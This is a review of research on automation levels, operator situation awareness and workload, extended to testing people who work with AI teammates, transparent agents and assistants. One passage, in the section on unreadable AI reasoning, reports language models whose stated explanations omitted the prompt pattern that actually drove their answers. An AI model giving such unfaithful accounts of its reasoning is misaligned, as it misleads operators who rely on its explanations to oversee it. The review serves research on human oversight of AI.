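In the invented chemical plant, the new display sorted the alarms but left operators to work out the cause. Software could also diagnose the fault, recommend a repair or carry it out. Since the 1990s, researchers have used SAGAT, the NASA-TLX and related measures to study how operators are affected as machines take over more of these steps. The usual summary is that more automation improves normal performance and reduces workload, but makes operators less aware of the situation and worse at taking over when the automation fails. Driving studies strongly support the claim about workload. The evidence on SA is more mixed, partly because people use the attention that automation frees in such different ways.

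### Stages and levels of automation

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model that divides automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Hospital software, for example, might highlight abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and deliver the drug through a pump.

Within each stage, the machine can do more or less of the work. When choosing a treatment, it might list several options, act on one unless the doctor objects, or act without asking. The stages are fairly independent, so a hospital could automate diagnosis completely and still leave treatment to the doctor.

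This makes "more automation" ambiguous. A system that diagnoses and carries out the treatment clearly automates more than an otherwise identical one that only diagnoses. But there is no agreed way to compare a system that does all of the diagnosis and nothing else with one that does a little at every stage.

### When an expert system picks the route

In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris had people choose driving routes with the help of an expert system and varied how much of the decision the system took over, from none to all. They linked low SA to slow decisions after an automation failure.

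A problem from one of their earlier studies, *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft* (Endsley and Kiris, 1993), shows what such a task involves. A driver is running late and can afford only four gallons of petrol. The fastest route takes 2 hours 10 minutes and 4.2 gallons, the next 2 hours 30 minutes and 3.2 gallons, and the slowest 3 hours 5 minutes and 3.0 gallons. The expert system gives the three routes probabilities of 25%, 63% and 12%. To solve the problem unaided, a person has to notice that the fastest route uses too much petrol, but they can get the right answer without noticing this if they accept the system's 63% option.

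In Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment, the SA loss appeared at Level 2 (comprehension) but not at Level 1 (perception), so people had seen the facts but understood them less well. The loss depended heavily on how much control people kept. Workload ratings did not change with the amount of automation, so they would not have revealed the loss on their own.

### Ten ways to share one task

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found almost the opposite. They divided a task into monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They defined ten levels of automation, unrelated to the three levels of SA, by assigning each of these functions to the person, the computer or both.

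| Level of automation | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
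| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

An earlier account, *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997), describes the task. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved at different speeds towards the centre of a screen. Thirty university students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and received penalties for those that reached the centre. They could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy.

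Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random moments and the student had to work manually for a minute. The other two had three SAGAT freezes each.

Under normal conditions, students dealt with the most boxes when the computer only helped carry out their own plans, as in action support and batch processing. Recovery from failures depended instead on whether students had been lining up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Students who had done so took longer to regain control and then dealt with fewer boxes. Kaber and Endsley suggest that these students were concentrating on what came next and overlooked the failure.

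SA differed significantly only at Level 2, comprehension. Students understood the priorities and progress of their tasks better when the computer made the selection or shared in it (automation levels 6, 8, 9 and 10) than under manual control or at the other levels. Endsley and Kaber also found that workload was lower when the computer took over selection.

This is probably because the students were very busy, so a computer that took over some decisions gave them time to follow what was happening. The expert system in the route-planning task, by contrast, did the thinking that would have taught people about the routes. Automation may help comprehension when it frees people's time without taking over the work they learn from.

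Better comprehension did not guarantee a better recovery. Automated decision making was one of the best levels of automation for SA, but it was also among the worst for taking over after a failure. A student can know which boxes matter most without knowing that the computer has just stopped processing them. A test of automation therefore needs queries about the automation itself, such as what it is doing now and what it will do next.

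The SA results also come from few freezes. Thirty students each completed two SAGAT trials, which makes 60 trials, or six per level if the trials were split equally. Three freezes per trial would give 18 per level, fewer than the 30 to 60 that Endsley considers adequate. The experiment could easily have missed differences in perception and projection.

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, extended this work to adaptive automation, in which control passes back and forth between the person and the computer to manage workload. As the level of automation rose, workload fell and SA improved slightly, but performance after failures showed no trend.

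### What eighteen experiments show together

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues looked for a general pattern in these inconsistent results. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, then again by performance, workload or SA, treating conditions as tied if they did not differ significantly. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 if the measure rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls with every increase and 0 if there is no trend.

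The table gives their averages and the results of seven experiments. Three have already been described, and the other four are Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000), Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012).

| Experiment | Normal performance | Performance after failure | Rated workload | SA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endsley and Kiris, 1995 | – | −0.84 | 0 | −0.84 |
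| Endsley and Kaber, 1999 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Kaber and colleagues, 2000 | 0.32 | −0.41 | −0.78 | −0.63 |
| Kaber and Endsley, 2004 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.26 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues, 2011 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Manzey and colleagues, 2012 | 0.91 | −0.82 | −0.91 | −0.71 |
| Average of all available experiments | 0.51 | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.29 |

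On average, more automation went with better performance in normal operation, lower workload, poorer SA and worse performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have further to fall. The explanation is that as a machine does more, its operator turns to other things and loses track of the automated task, without anyone noticing until the machine stops.

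If this is right, the best degree of automation depends on how often the machine fails and how much a failure costs. Suppose a more automated control system saves a plant $1,000 a day but makes each failure $500,000 more expensive, because operators recover more slowly. The system saves money overall only if failures are more than 500 days apart.

The average for normal performance has the strongest support of the four. It comes from 16 experiments, only one of which found a decline. The SA average comes from 11 experiments, of which five found a loss, four found no trend and two found an improvement. Its p-value is about 0.05 in a one-tailed test, which checks only for a loss, and about 0.10 in a two-tailed test, which also allows for an improvement like the one Endsley and Kaber found.

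The average correlation between automation and workload probably contains a mistake. Onnasch and colleagues recorded a strong rise in workload with automation for Endsley and Kaber's experiment (0.80), but Endsley and Kaber reported lower workload when the computer took over selection, as it does at the highest levels of automation. The sign may have been reversed. The published p-value of 0.05 is also wrong, since the 12 correlations behind the average give a one-tailed p-value of about 0.11. Changing 0.80 to −0.80 moves the average from −0.24 to −0.38 and the p-value to about 0.02, so the evidence that automation lowers workload is probably stronger than the published analysis suggests.

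A bigger problem is what Onnasch and colleagues counted as SA. They combined SAGAT scores with self-ratings such as SART, and with errors such as following wrong advice or missing a problem that the automation had not flagged. SART scores partly reflect workload. The errors are performance failures, so they can't be independent evidence that poor SA causes such failures. The combined measure also doesn't separate the three SA levels, so it can't show whether the losses were usually in comprehension, as they were in the route-planning experiment.

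Onnasch and colleagues point out that two experiments, from 2000 and 2012, found both a large trade-off between normal performance and recovery and clear SA losses. But the 2011 experiment had the largest possible trade-off (1 and −1) and no trend in SA. Its operators may have recovered badly for another reason, such as lost practice, or the SA measure may have missed what they needed to know.

In six of the experiments in the meta-analysis, the more automated system helped to choose actions as well as analyse information. The average correlation with performance after failure was −0.90 in this group, so Onnasch and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery matters. The advice is sensible, but only two of the six experiments measured recovery. These are the 2011 and 2012 experiments in the table, both from Onnasch's own research group.

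### Drivers with attention to spare

The evidence on workload is much better for cars. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead while the driver steers. In highly automated driving, the car also steers, and the driver doesn't have to watch the road constantly but must take over when asked. De Winter, Happee and colleagues reviewed studies of both in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (2014). For highly automated driving, they included any system that controlled both speed and steering.

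Across 32 studies, rated workload averaged 43.5 out of 100 for manual driving, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control and 22.7 for highly automated driving. These averages mix NASA-TLX scores with scores from the Rating Scale Mental Effort, a single scale, and each comes from a partly different set of studies. The comparison is cleaner in the seven experiments that used the Raw TLX for all three kinds of driving, where workload averaged 58.7 for manual driving, 51.0 with adaptive cruise control and 17.6 for highly automated driving.

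The order is the same, but the last step is even larger. Mark Young and Neville Stanton ran six of the seven experiments, so the exact figures may reflect their simulator and tasks. In four of those six, highly automated driving scored between 11 and 13, about the same as waiting did in Grier's meta-analysis.

In studies with tasks on an in-car display, drivers also completed 12% more tasks with adaptive cruise control than when driving manually, and 161% more in highly automated driving. Drivers using adaptive cruise control still have to steer, so they must look at the road and make a correction at least every three seconds or so. Highly automated driving removes this requirement because the car steers itself.

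De Winter and colleagues found that automated driving could improve or worsen SA, depending on what drivers did while the vehicle drove itself. In a study of military vehicles, researchers told 12 drivers to spot as many objects as possible, such as barrels and cones. The drivers found 47% when their vehicle followed a convoy automatically and 39% when they drove it themselves. In another experiment, drivers had to do visual tasks unrelated to driving. They noticed 63% of the sheep and police cars that suddenly appeared at the roadside in highly automated driving and 77% in manual driving.

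Adaptive cruise control can improve drivers' SAGAT scores. In an experiment by Ma and Kaber with nine drivers per group, those with adaptive cruise control averaged 83% and those without it averaged 68%. In a follow-up, the averages were 77% and 52%. Presumably, the cruise control left drivers more attention for the traffic, and they still had to watch the road to steer.

Drivers often choose to use the attention that automation frees for something other than driving. In one simulator study, they used a DVD player for 32.5% of the time in highly automated driving, 4.0% with adaptive cruise control and 2.6% when driving manually. On a test track, eight of 30 people fell asleep while riding in an automated car, although they had been warned that its steering might fail and that they would have to intervene.

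Experimenters can therefore influence the SA result without meaning to. If they tell participants to look out for hazards, automation may seem to improve SA, even though most drivers would not watch so carefully on an ordinary drive. A display task that measures spare capacity has the opposite effect, because it draws drivers' eyes away from the road. A study of how automation affects ordinary drivers should include a condition in which participants may do what they like, and should record what they choose to do.

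How well drivers take over also depends on how much warning they get. In one experiment, a highly automated system failed two seconds before a bend and sounded an alarm only at that moment. None of the five drivers kept the car on the road. In another experiment, inattentive drivers who had five or seven seconds' warning all avoided a stationary object. Those with five seconds were less likely to check their mirrors and more likely to brake than to steer around it. Drivers can evidently avoid a crash without having time to rebuild a full picture of the traffic.

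Most of these experiments ran for about an hour in simulators, which may be too short for the effects of boredom or familiarity to appear. One comparison found equal workload in manual and automated driving after ten minutes but a clear difference after 50, because manual driving had become more tiring.

The results also don't apply directly to systems such as BlueCruise, which steer but require the driver to keep watching. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) is a meta-analysis of research on this partial automation, undertaken because earlier findings conflicted. Some studies had found unsuitable levels of workload, and others about the same workload as in manual driving. Some had also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often. Both workload findings are plausible, since watching a machine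 that rarely needs help can be dull or tiring.

Warnings can make a distracted person aware of some of what they missed, but perhaps only of the information the warnings convey. In *Buzz Buzz*, warnings affected answers about an accident but not about road construction.

### The exception in the control room

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the trade-off in full-scale simulations of nuclear control rooms with licensed operators and did not find it. If it does not appear in such simulations, designers of power stations have little reason to accept less automation to preserve situation awareness.

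Jamieson and Skraaning argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind as well as in degree. In their view, a complex system's behaviour emerges from the interaction of its parts, which makes it essentially unpredictable. They therefore doubt that anyone can use experiments on simpler tasks to predict how a control-room crew will perform, and they prefer to draw design principles from studies of complex work.

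They made this argument in a reply to Kaber, who had helped develop the ten levels of automation but had become concerned about the inconsistent results of individual experiments. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off model and argues that simplifying some parts of it and elaborating others can meet some of Kaber's concerns. Endsley (2018) also defends the approach in *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design*. Others still treat the matter as settled. Johnson (2025), for example, cites the meta-analysis as showing clear trade-offs.

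Differences of degree between the tasks could explain much of the disagreement. In the box-clearing experiment, one student had to take over at once from a computer that had stopped completely. A control room has a crew, written procedures and alarms, and many faults develop slowly enough for people to look things up. The driving results show how much difference time can make. If time matters as much in power stations, the trade-off should reappear there when a fault leaves the crew only seconds to act.

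Training may also matter. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, and Air Force personnel who were new to the task in another. When automation fails, a licensed operator can draw on years of practice and a good idea of how the plant behaves, which someone who learned the task that morning lacks. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but only three experiments used experts, which is too few to tell. One of the three, Metzger and Parasuraman's study of air traffic controllers, found no trend in any measure.

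The way situation awareness is measured could make automation appear to reduce it in laboratory studies, or hide a real loss in control-room studies. Operators score lower on SAGAT when they rely on the displays instead of memory, and automation could lower their scores further if they memorise less. In a control-room study, queries about the state of the plant might miss confusion about what the automation is doing. Collier and Follesø's queries, for example, concern plant measurements, so a researcher studying automation would need to add queries about the automation itself.

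Few crews are available for such studies, so they can also miss a real effect. If ten crews each work with both low and high automation, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a loss of SA only when the average loss is about as large as the standard deviation of the loss across crews. If the average loss were ten percentage points and the standard deviation 20, the difference would probably not be statistically significant.

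Researchers could test these explanations separately by giving students and licensed operators the same simplified plant and automation, and varying how quickly each fault becomes dangerous. Both groups would answer the same queries about the plant and the automation shortly before each failure, deal with the fault, and rate their workload separately for the quiet period and the takeover. If only the students recovered badly, training would be the likely explanation. If both groups recovered badly from fast faults and well from slow ones, the time available would matter more. If recovery worsened while SA scores stayed the same, the researchers would need better queries or an explanation other than SA.

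## SAGAT in tests of AI teammates and decision aids

Like tests of other automation, a SAGAT test of people who work with AI needs queries about the AI as well as the world around it. If software recommends turning an aircraft, the air traffic controller needs to know what the software is recommending, why, how reliable the recommendation is and what the software will do next. These queries are fairly easy to write because they fit Endsley's three levels, but they are harder to score. A simulator's log records where every aircraft is, but not why a neural network recommended turning one aircraft rather than another.

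### An example set of queries

Imagine a program that looks for conflicts between aircraft and recommends a manoeuvre to the controller. If the controller doesn't respond within two minutes, the program sends the instruction to the pilot itself. These queries would suit a test of it:

| Query | SA level | Source of the true answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which aircraft does the program recommend turning? | 1 | The program's log |
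| What confidence does the display show for that recommendation? | 1 | The program's log |
| Which aircraft is the turn meant to avoid? | 2 | Remove nearby aircraft one at a time and see when the recommendation disappears |
| Would the program recommend the same turn without the storm? | 2 | Run it again without the storm |
| How often is the program right in traffic like this? | 2 | Its record in similar scenarios |
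| What will the program do if you don't respond? | 3 | Let a copy of the simulation run on |
| What will it recommend if the pilot refuses? | 3 | Run a copy in which the pilot refuses |

Two of the queries concern the program's displayed confidence, because a controller can read the figure without knowing how reliable it is. Suppose the display shows 90% near a storm, where the program is right only 70% of the time. A controller who remembers the 90% has perceived the figure, but understands it only if they expect the program to be wrong about three times in ten.

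The test should also include ordinary queries about the traffic, because a controller who studies the program's reasons closely may have less attention left for the aircraft. Queries about the program alone would not reveal this.

### When nobody can read the AI's reasons

When a program follows written rules, researchers can look up the reason for an action, but a neural network has no such rules to consult. Many AI systems can explain their actions in words, but these explanations may be wrong, which makes them a poor standard for scoring operators' answers. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always "A". This made language models more likely to answer "A", but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. A query scored against such an explanation would test whether the operator remembers the explanation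 rather than understands the AI.

Experiments on the AI provide better answers. Researchers can save the state of the simulation at the freeze, change one thing and run the AI again. If the AI no longer recommends the turn when they remove the storm, the storm was one of the reasons for it. If the AI still recommends the turn, the storm may still have been a reason, because the storm and a closed military zone might each be enough to rule out the direct route. Researchers would need to remove both to find out.

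When an AI behaves partly at random, researchers need to run it repeatedly from the same starting point to find out whether a query about its next action has a reasonable answer. It does if the AI turns the same aircraft in 97 of 100 runs. If the AI turns one aircraft in 55 runs and another in 45, researchers should either drop the query or ask the operator how predictable the AI is at that moment.

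### Two frameworks based on the three levels

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) used Endsley's levels to organise what an AI system's display should show. They were working on military robots and other *agents*, programs that act with some independence. At level 1 of their model, the display shows the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. At level 2, it shows the agent's reasoning and the constraints the agent considers. At level 3, it shows the outcomes the agent predicts and how uncertain they are.

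Unlike SA levels, which describe what a person knows, these transparency levels describe what is on the screen. They also don't have to build on each other. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. They also don't expect transparency always to increase trust, because an operator who sees that an agent is unreliable should trust it less.

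Explainable AI is the attempt to make an AI system's behaviour understandable to its users. In *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) divide what users need to know into three levels. The first covers what the system did or decided, the second why, and the third what it will do next, what it would do in a similar case, or what would have to change for it to produce a different result. They suggest using SAGAT to find out whether an explanation has given people this knowledge.

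This is stricter than asking users whether they found an explanation clear, because people can feel they understand a system and still predict its behaviour wrongly. Sanneman and Shah also recommend measuring workload, trust and team performance.

The two frameworks classify some information differently. Chen and colleagues put an agent's goals at level 1, while Sanneman and Shah put them at level 2 because goals help explain actions. A query about what a robot is trying to achieve could therefore count as perception in one study and comprehension in another, which is another reason for researchers to publish their queries.

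### A robot that displays its reasons

The US Army Research Laboratory tested the transparency model with a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports the experiment, in which 45 students watched the robot's progress on a map. One group saw only the state of the robot's resources, such as its battery and communications. A second also saw the zones that helped or endangered it, and a third saw predictions and uncertainty as well. Each student answered eight queries 18 times.

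The displays made no clear difference to the answers that all three groups could work out. The two groups with more information also did equally well, although only one of them had predictions. But none of the eight queries was about the future, so the test couldn't have shown whether the predictions improved projection. The topics included which resources were in good condition, which hazard the robot had last passed through and why its resources had fallen.

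On the query about why resources had fallen, students with the basic display got 31% of the answers right, compared with 86% and 79% in the other groups. The basic display didn't contain the reason, so the correct answer for those students was "I don't know". Boyce and colleagues considered this unfair and left the query out of the comparison of all three groups. If the 31% was scored by that rule, students with no information about the cause still gave one about 70% of the time.

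Either choice is defensible, depending on the question. An operator who needs to know the reason is worse off with a display that omits it, and a SAGAT score should reflect that. But a higher score with the fuller display might show only that people can read an answer shown on the screen.

*Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) describes a later experiment in which 60 people monitored the robot while looking out for threats. Each person used four displays, which added reasons, then predictions, then uncertainty to the basic information. This time the queries covered all three SA levels. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of research using the model, Level 1 scores didn't differ between displays. People understood the robot's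 reasoning and predicted its future state better when the display included predictions than when it added only reasons. Adding uncertainty brought no further benefit. Workload didn't differ between displays.

The improvement in comprehension is surprising, because both displays showed the reason for the robot's actions. Perhaps seeing what the robot expected to happen helped people make sense of its choice. The improvement in projection is easier to explain, since the display showed predicted resource use and arrival time. Someone who reads a predicted arrival time and repeats it a minute later has remembered a number, which is closer to perception than projection. A harder test would include questions about something the display doesn't predict, or occasions when its prediction is clearly wrong.

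In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2024), Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir systematically reviewed 17 experiments. They found that transparency tended to improve SA and performance without adding workload when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised agents. But the results for all three measures varied with the task, the kind of agent and how well designers had integrated the information into the main display. The reviewers drew no similarly favourable conclusion about people who only monitored an agent.

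Findings on whether transparency adds to workload are mixed, as two studies cited in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* show. Mercado and colleagues (2016) found that operators of a planning agent performed better with more transparency and reported no more workload. Helldin and colleagues (2014) found that people classified targets more accurately when they could see how uncertain the software was, but they also took longer and reported more workload. Designers therefore can't assume that showing more information won't slow people down or add to their workload.

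### Explanations for novices and experts

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) reports an experiment similar in approach to Sanneman and Shah's proposal. People worked with a robot teammate in the video game Minecraft. The researchers used SAGAT, with queries at each of the three levels, and found that explanations of the robot's behaviour improved SA.

A second experiment tested whether explanations also improved teamwork. Novices benefited from them, although processing the information took mental effort. Experts performed worse with explanations, probably because studying the explanations distracted them from a task they could already do well. Researchers who measured only SA would have missed this decline and recommended the explanations to everyone.

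### What three recent studies asked

Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, compared ways of preparing people to work with an AI agent. Each of the 60 participants controlled a simulated aircraft while a rule-based agent flew another, and the pair had to identify targets and weapons on a map. Twenty participants first read a six-page description of the agent, modelled on the "model cards" that developers publish about machine-learning systems. Another 20 had a practice round with the agent, and the last 20 learned only how to give it commands.

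Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes. The game froze every minute for SAGAT queries, three times per round and 12 times in total. Each freeze had four queries, so each person answered 48. The queries that the researchers describe covered the two aircraft's locations and remaining health, which are all Level 1 information.

SA scores were similar in all three groups, but these queries were unlikely to reveal any benefit of the preparation, because reading how an agent chooses its targets doesn't help people remember where it is. The freezes were also regular, contrary to Endsley's advice, so people could prepare for them. Still, the preparation seems to have taught people something. Those who had read about the agent or practised with it were more likely to send its aircraft, which could withstand more damage, to do the dangerous job of identifying weapons.

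Bowers and colleagues used a separate three-question quiz at the end to test whether people could predict the agent's behaviour. Average scores were 1.85 for those who had read the document, 1.84 for those who had practised and 1.50 for the rest, and the differences were not significant. If every question had two possible answers, as the published example does, guessing would give an average of 1.5. With three such questions and 20 people per group, the true difference between two groups would have to be about 0.8 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

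One quiz question was whether the agent would prioritize a quarter of the map with six more targets than the others. The correct answer was no, because the agent's rule required at least seven more. Only 45% of those who had read the document answered correctly, which fits most people's view that the agent's formulas were too complicated to use during the game. Asking such questions at the 12 freezes would have measured Levels 2 and 3 much better, although they might also have taught people how the agent worked.

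Participants completed the NASA-TLX only once, after the last round. Those who had practised with the agent reported more effort and frustration, but a single rating can't show when in the game the difference arose or how much the 12 interruptions contributed to it.

In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) had 31 people use a tablet to help 20 simulated robots find a target. The robots searched by themselves but couldn't detect certain hazards, so the operator had to mark areas for them to avoid. Each person completed six five-minute tasks. Each task included two freezes with 14 queries apiece and ended with SART, the self-rating questionnaire. Across the six tasks, each person was asked 168 freeze queries.

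The researchers used a goal-directed task analysis to derive queries at all three SA levels. Level 1 (perception) covered the positions of the robots and hazards, Level 2 (comprehension) covered how the robots were spread out around the target, and Level 3 (projection) covered how many were likely to enter a hazard within seconds. The analysis did not include why the robots moved as they did, so the queries did not test understanding of the rules that drove the swarm.

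People with higher SAGAT scores tended to get the robots closer to the target, with a correlation of −0.61 between score and final distance. The correlations were also around −0.6 for Level 1 and Level 3 queries, but only −0.32 for Level 2. With 31 people, chance could explain that difference. Wattearachchi and colleagues also based these figures on each person's second attempt, partly because it produced more significant correlations than the first, and choosing data this way makes a relationship look stronger than it is.

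SART did not correlate significantly with performance. Its reported correlation with SAGAT was −0.51, which means that people who knew more tended to rate their awareness lower. Wattearachchi and colleagues conclude the opposite, so either the minus sign or their conclusion is wrong. If the sign is right, the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, since an approximate 95% interval runs from −0.73 to −0.19. It may be that people who followed the swarm closely were more conscious of what they were missing. Until someone checks the data, we can't tell from this study whether self-ratings agree with SAGAT in this task.

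Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, tested 66 people who supervised two self-driving ground vehicles. The vehicles sometimes stopped and requested help, and sometimes marked the wrong objects as targets. After a first trial, each person reviewed parts of it with an experimenter and then completed a second trial. One group watched a replay in the spectator interface, which used colours to show hazards and whether each vehicle was driving itself. Another group watched an ordinary screen recording, and a third heard only a spoken description.

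Each trial had five freezes. At each one, people answered one perception, one comprehension and one projection query about each vehicle, so the maximum score was 30. Of the three studies, this one covered the levels most evenly, but Dallas and colleagues analysed only the total score. The interface was supposed to make the vehicles' behaviour easier to understand, and separate scores could have shown whether comprehension improved even if perception did not.

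Average SA improved by 19% with the spectator interface, 10% with the screen recording and 20% with the spoken description. These differences were not significant (p = .64), although the summary at the start of the paper says that the interface improved SA more than the alternatives did. That claim is based on the 28 people who had scored below average in the first trial. Their improvements were 72%, 22% and 42% respectively, but these differences were not significant either (p = .10). Percentages also exaggerate gains from a low starting point. An 8-point rise is a 100% improvement for someone who started at 8 points but a 40% improvement for someone who started at 20.

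### Inferring awareness without a freeze

A robot can't pause the real world to ask its human teammate questions. If it could work out what the person already knew, it could mention only what the person had missed. Gaze and physiological signals could provide this information, but measuring them usually requires the person to wear sensors or stay in front of a camera. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) infer what the person knows using only the robot's own camera and depth sensor.

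Their robot follows a person through a house in which objects have moved. It keeps one map of where it has seen each object and another of where the person probably believes each object to be. Whenever the robot sees the person, it estimates their position, the direction they are facing and the route they have taken since it last saw them. It then updates the second map with the objects that would have been in view along the way. This "belief state" covers only Level 1, the objects and their locations.

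In a simulated house, each object's inferred location was on average about 0.36 metres from where the simulated person believed it was. Much of this error came from imperfections in the simulator. Kolb and colleagues then had a language model choose which of the objects the person didn't know about were relevant to an activity such as cooking. With one prompting method, 77% of the objects the model chose were relevant, but it found only 41% of the relevant ones. With another, it found 86% of them, but only 56% of its choices were relevant. They prefer the first method because they expect people to find irrelevant messages annoying.

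Unlike real people, the simulated person noticed everything in view. The robot also estimates the direction of a person's gaze from their hips and shoulders. If a system had used this method on the driver in San Antonio, it would have assumed he saw the Honda for as long as it was in front of him, even while he was looking at the centre console. Kolb and colleagues acknowledge that they assume perfect perception, and say that nobody has yet collected real people's answers to SA questions in a realistic home or workplace. Researchers could use freezes to collect those answers, compare them with the robot's predictions, and then teach the robot how likely people are to notice an object that they pass at a given distance or angle.

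Levels 2 and 3 would be harder to infer. A camera can show that someone had a clear view of a robot's display, but not whether they understood why the robot had changed course or what they expected it to do next.

### Where freezing the task makes little sense

A radiologist reading an X-ray alongside an AI's suggestion has no changing situation to track. If a researcher blanked the image, the queries would test the radiologist's memory of something that normally stays in view. Sanneman and Shah's levels still apply, because their third level includes what a system would do in a similar case. The researcher could leave the image visible, ask the radiologist whether the AI would still report a fracture if a particular shadow were absent, and check the answer by running the AI on an edited image. The study should also include cases the AI gets wrong, to see whether radiologists who understand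 it better catch more of its mistakes.

Conversational assistants cause different problems. Users set the pace and can scroll back, so interrupting them and hiding the text would create a difficulty they don't normally face. Each conversation also takes its own course, which makes it hard to prepare queries in advance. The right answers may be unclear too. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that people often judge such systems' output by its usefulness or suitability rather than its correctness. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving every participant the same documents and the same prepared draft from an assistant, then asking which statements the documents support and which the assistant added.

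With an agent that works alone for hours, a random freeze would usually find the person doing something else. A low score would then show only that the person had delegated the job, which was the point of using the agent. What matters is how well people understand the work when they return to it or when the agent asks for permission to continue. For an agent that writes software, useful queries at that moment might be:

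- Which files has the agent changed?
- Which of its actions can't be undone?
- Why did it abandon its original plan?
- What will it do if you approve the next step?

Researchers can answer the first two questions from the agent's log and the others by running copies of the agent from the same point. They should let people consult the log and time their answers, as in SPAM, because few supervisors would rely on memory when approving hours of the agent's work.

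A good SAGAT score at one checkpoint may not predict a good score later. Lou and colleagues argue that people and AI agents can share an understanding at one moment and lose it later, because the agent revises its plans as it works. The agent's behaviour can also change between sessions if the developer updates the model or gives it new tools. Someone who correctly predicted the agent's next step before such a change might be wrong about the same situation afterwards, so researchers need to record the version they tested and repeat the Level 3 queries after each update.

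## The NASA-TLX in tests of AI assistants

Many AI assistants do work that researchers can't usefully freeze, such as drafting a doctor's notes or explaining code, but researchers can give the NASA-TLX to anyone who has just finished a task. It also measures workload, which developers of AI tools often promise to reduce. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies that measured workload or burnout with established questionnaires, and 16 of them used the NASA-TLX or something derived from it. Computing researchers already used it regularly. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reports that it appeared in nearly 10% of the papers at the 2024 CHI conference.

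### What a fall in the score can mean

A lower NASA-TLX score may not show why an AI assistant reduced workload. Suppose doctors rate the workload of writing up a consultation at 60 when they type the notes themselves and at 40 when a program drafts them. The program may have saved them typing while they still check every sentence. They may be checking less because the draft reads well and looks finished. Or they may also be relying on the program to work out what is wrong with the patient instead of doing so themselves. Ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort would probably fall in all three cases. The performance rating wouldn't distinguish between them either, since doctors who overlook a mistake in the draft will think they did well.

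Other measures can separate the explanations, as in these imaginary results for three groups of doctors:

| | Only typing saved | Less checking | Judgement handed over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw TLX | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Time spent checking each draft | 90 seconds | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Planted errors corrected | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Questions about the patient answered correctly without the notes | 85% | 80% | 50% |

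Checking time alone is weak evidence of a careful review, because a doctor may also take longer after an interruption such as a phone call. Researchers who count corrected errors should also count the correct statements that doctors changed for no good reason, because a doctor who rewrites every draft will remove all the planted errors even if they noticed none of them.

If the software recommends a diagnosis, researchers can measure how often people accept a wrong one. They need a comparison group without the software. If 30% of doctors give a wrong diagnosis after the software suggests it, and 10% give the same diagnosis unaided, the advice probably misled about 20% of the doctors who saw it.

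Planting errors in the notes of real patients would be dangerous. Researchers can instead use acted consultations, or compare doctors' signed notes with recordings of what patients said.

None of the 21 studies in the review used a validated instrument to measure excessive trust in the software or the effort of checking its output. Gong and colleagues therefore say the evidence can't show whether AI reduces clinicians' mental burden or moves it from writing to checking.

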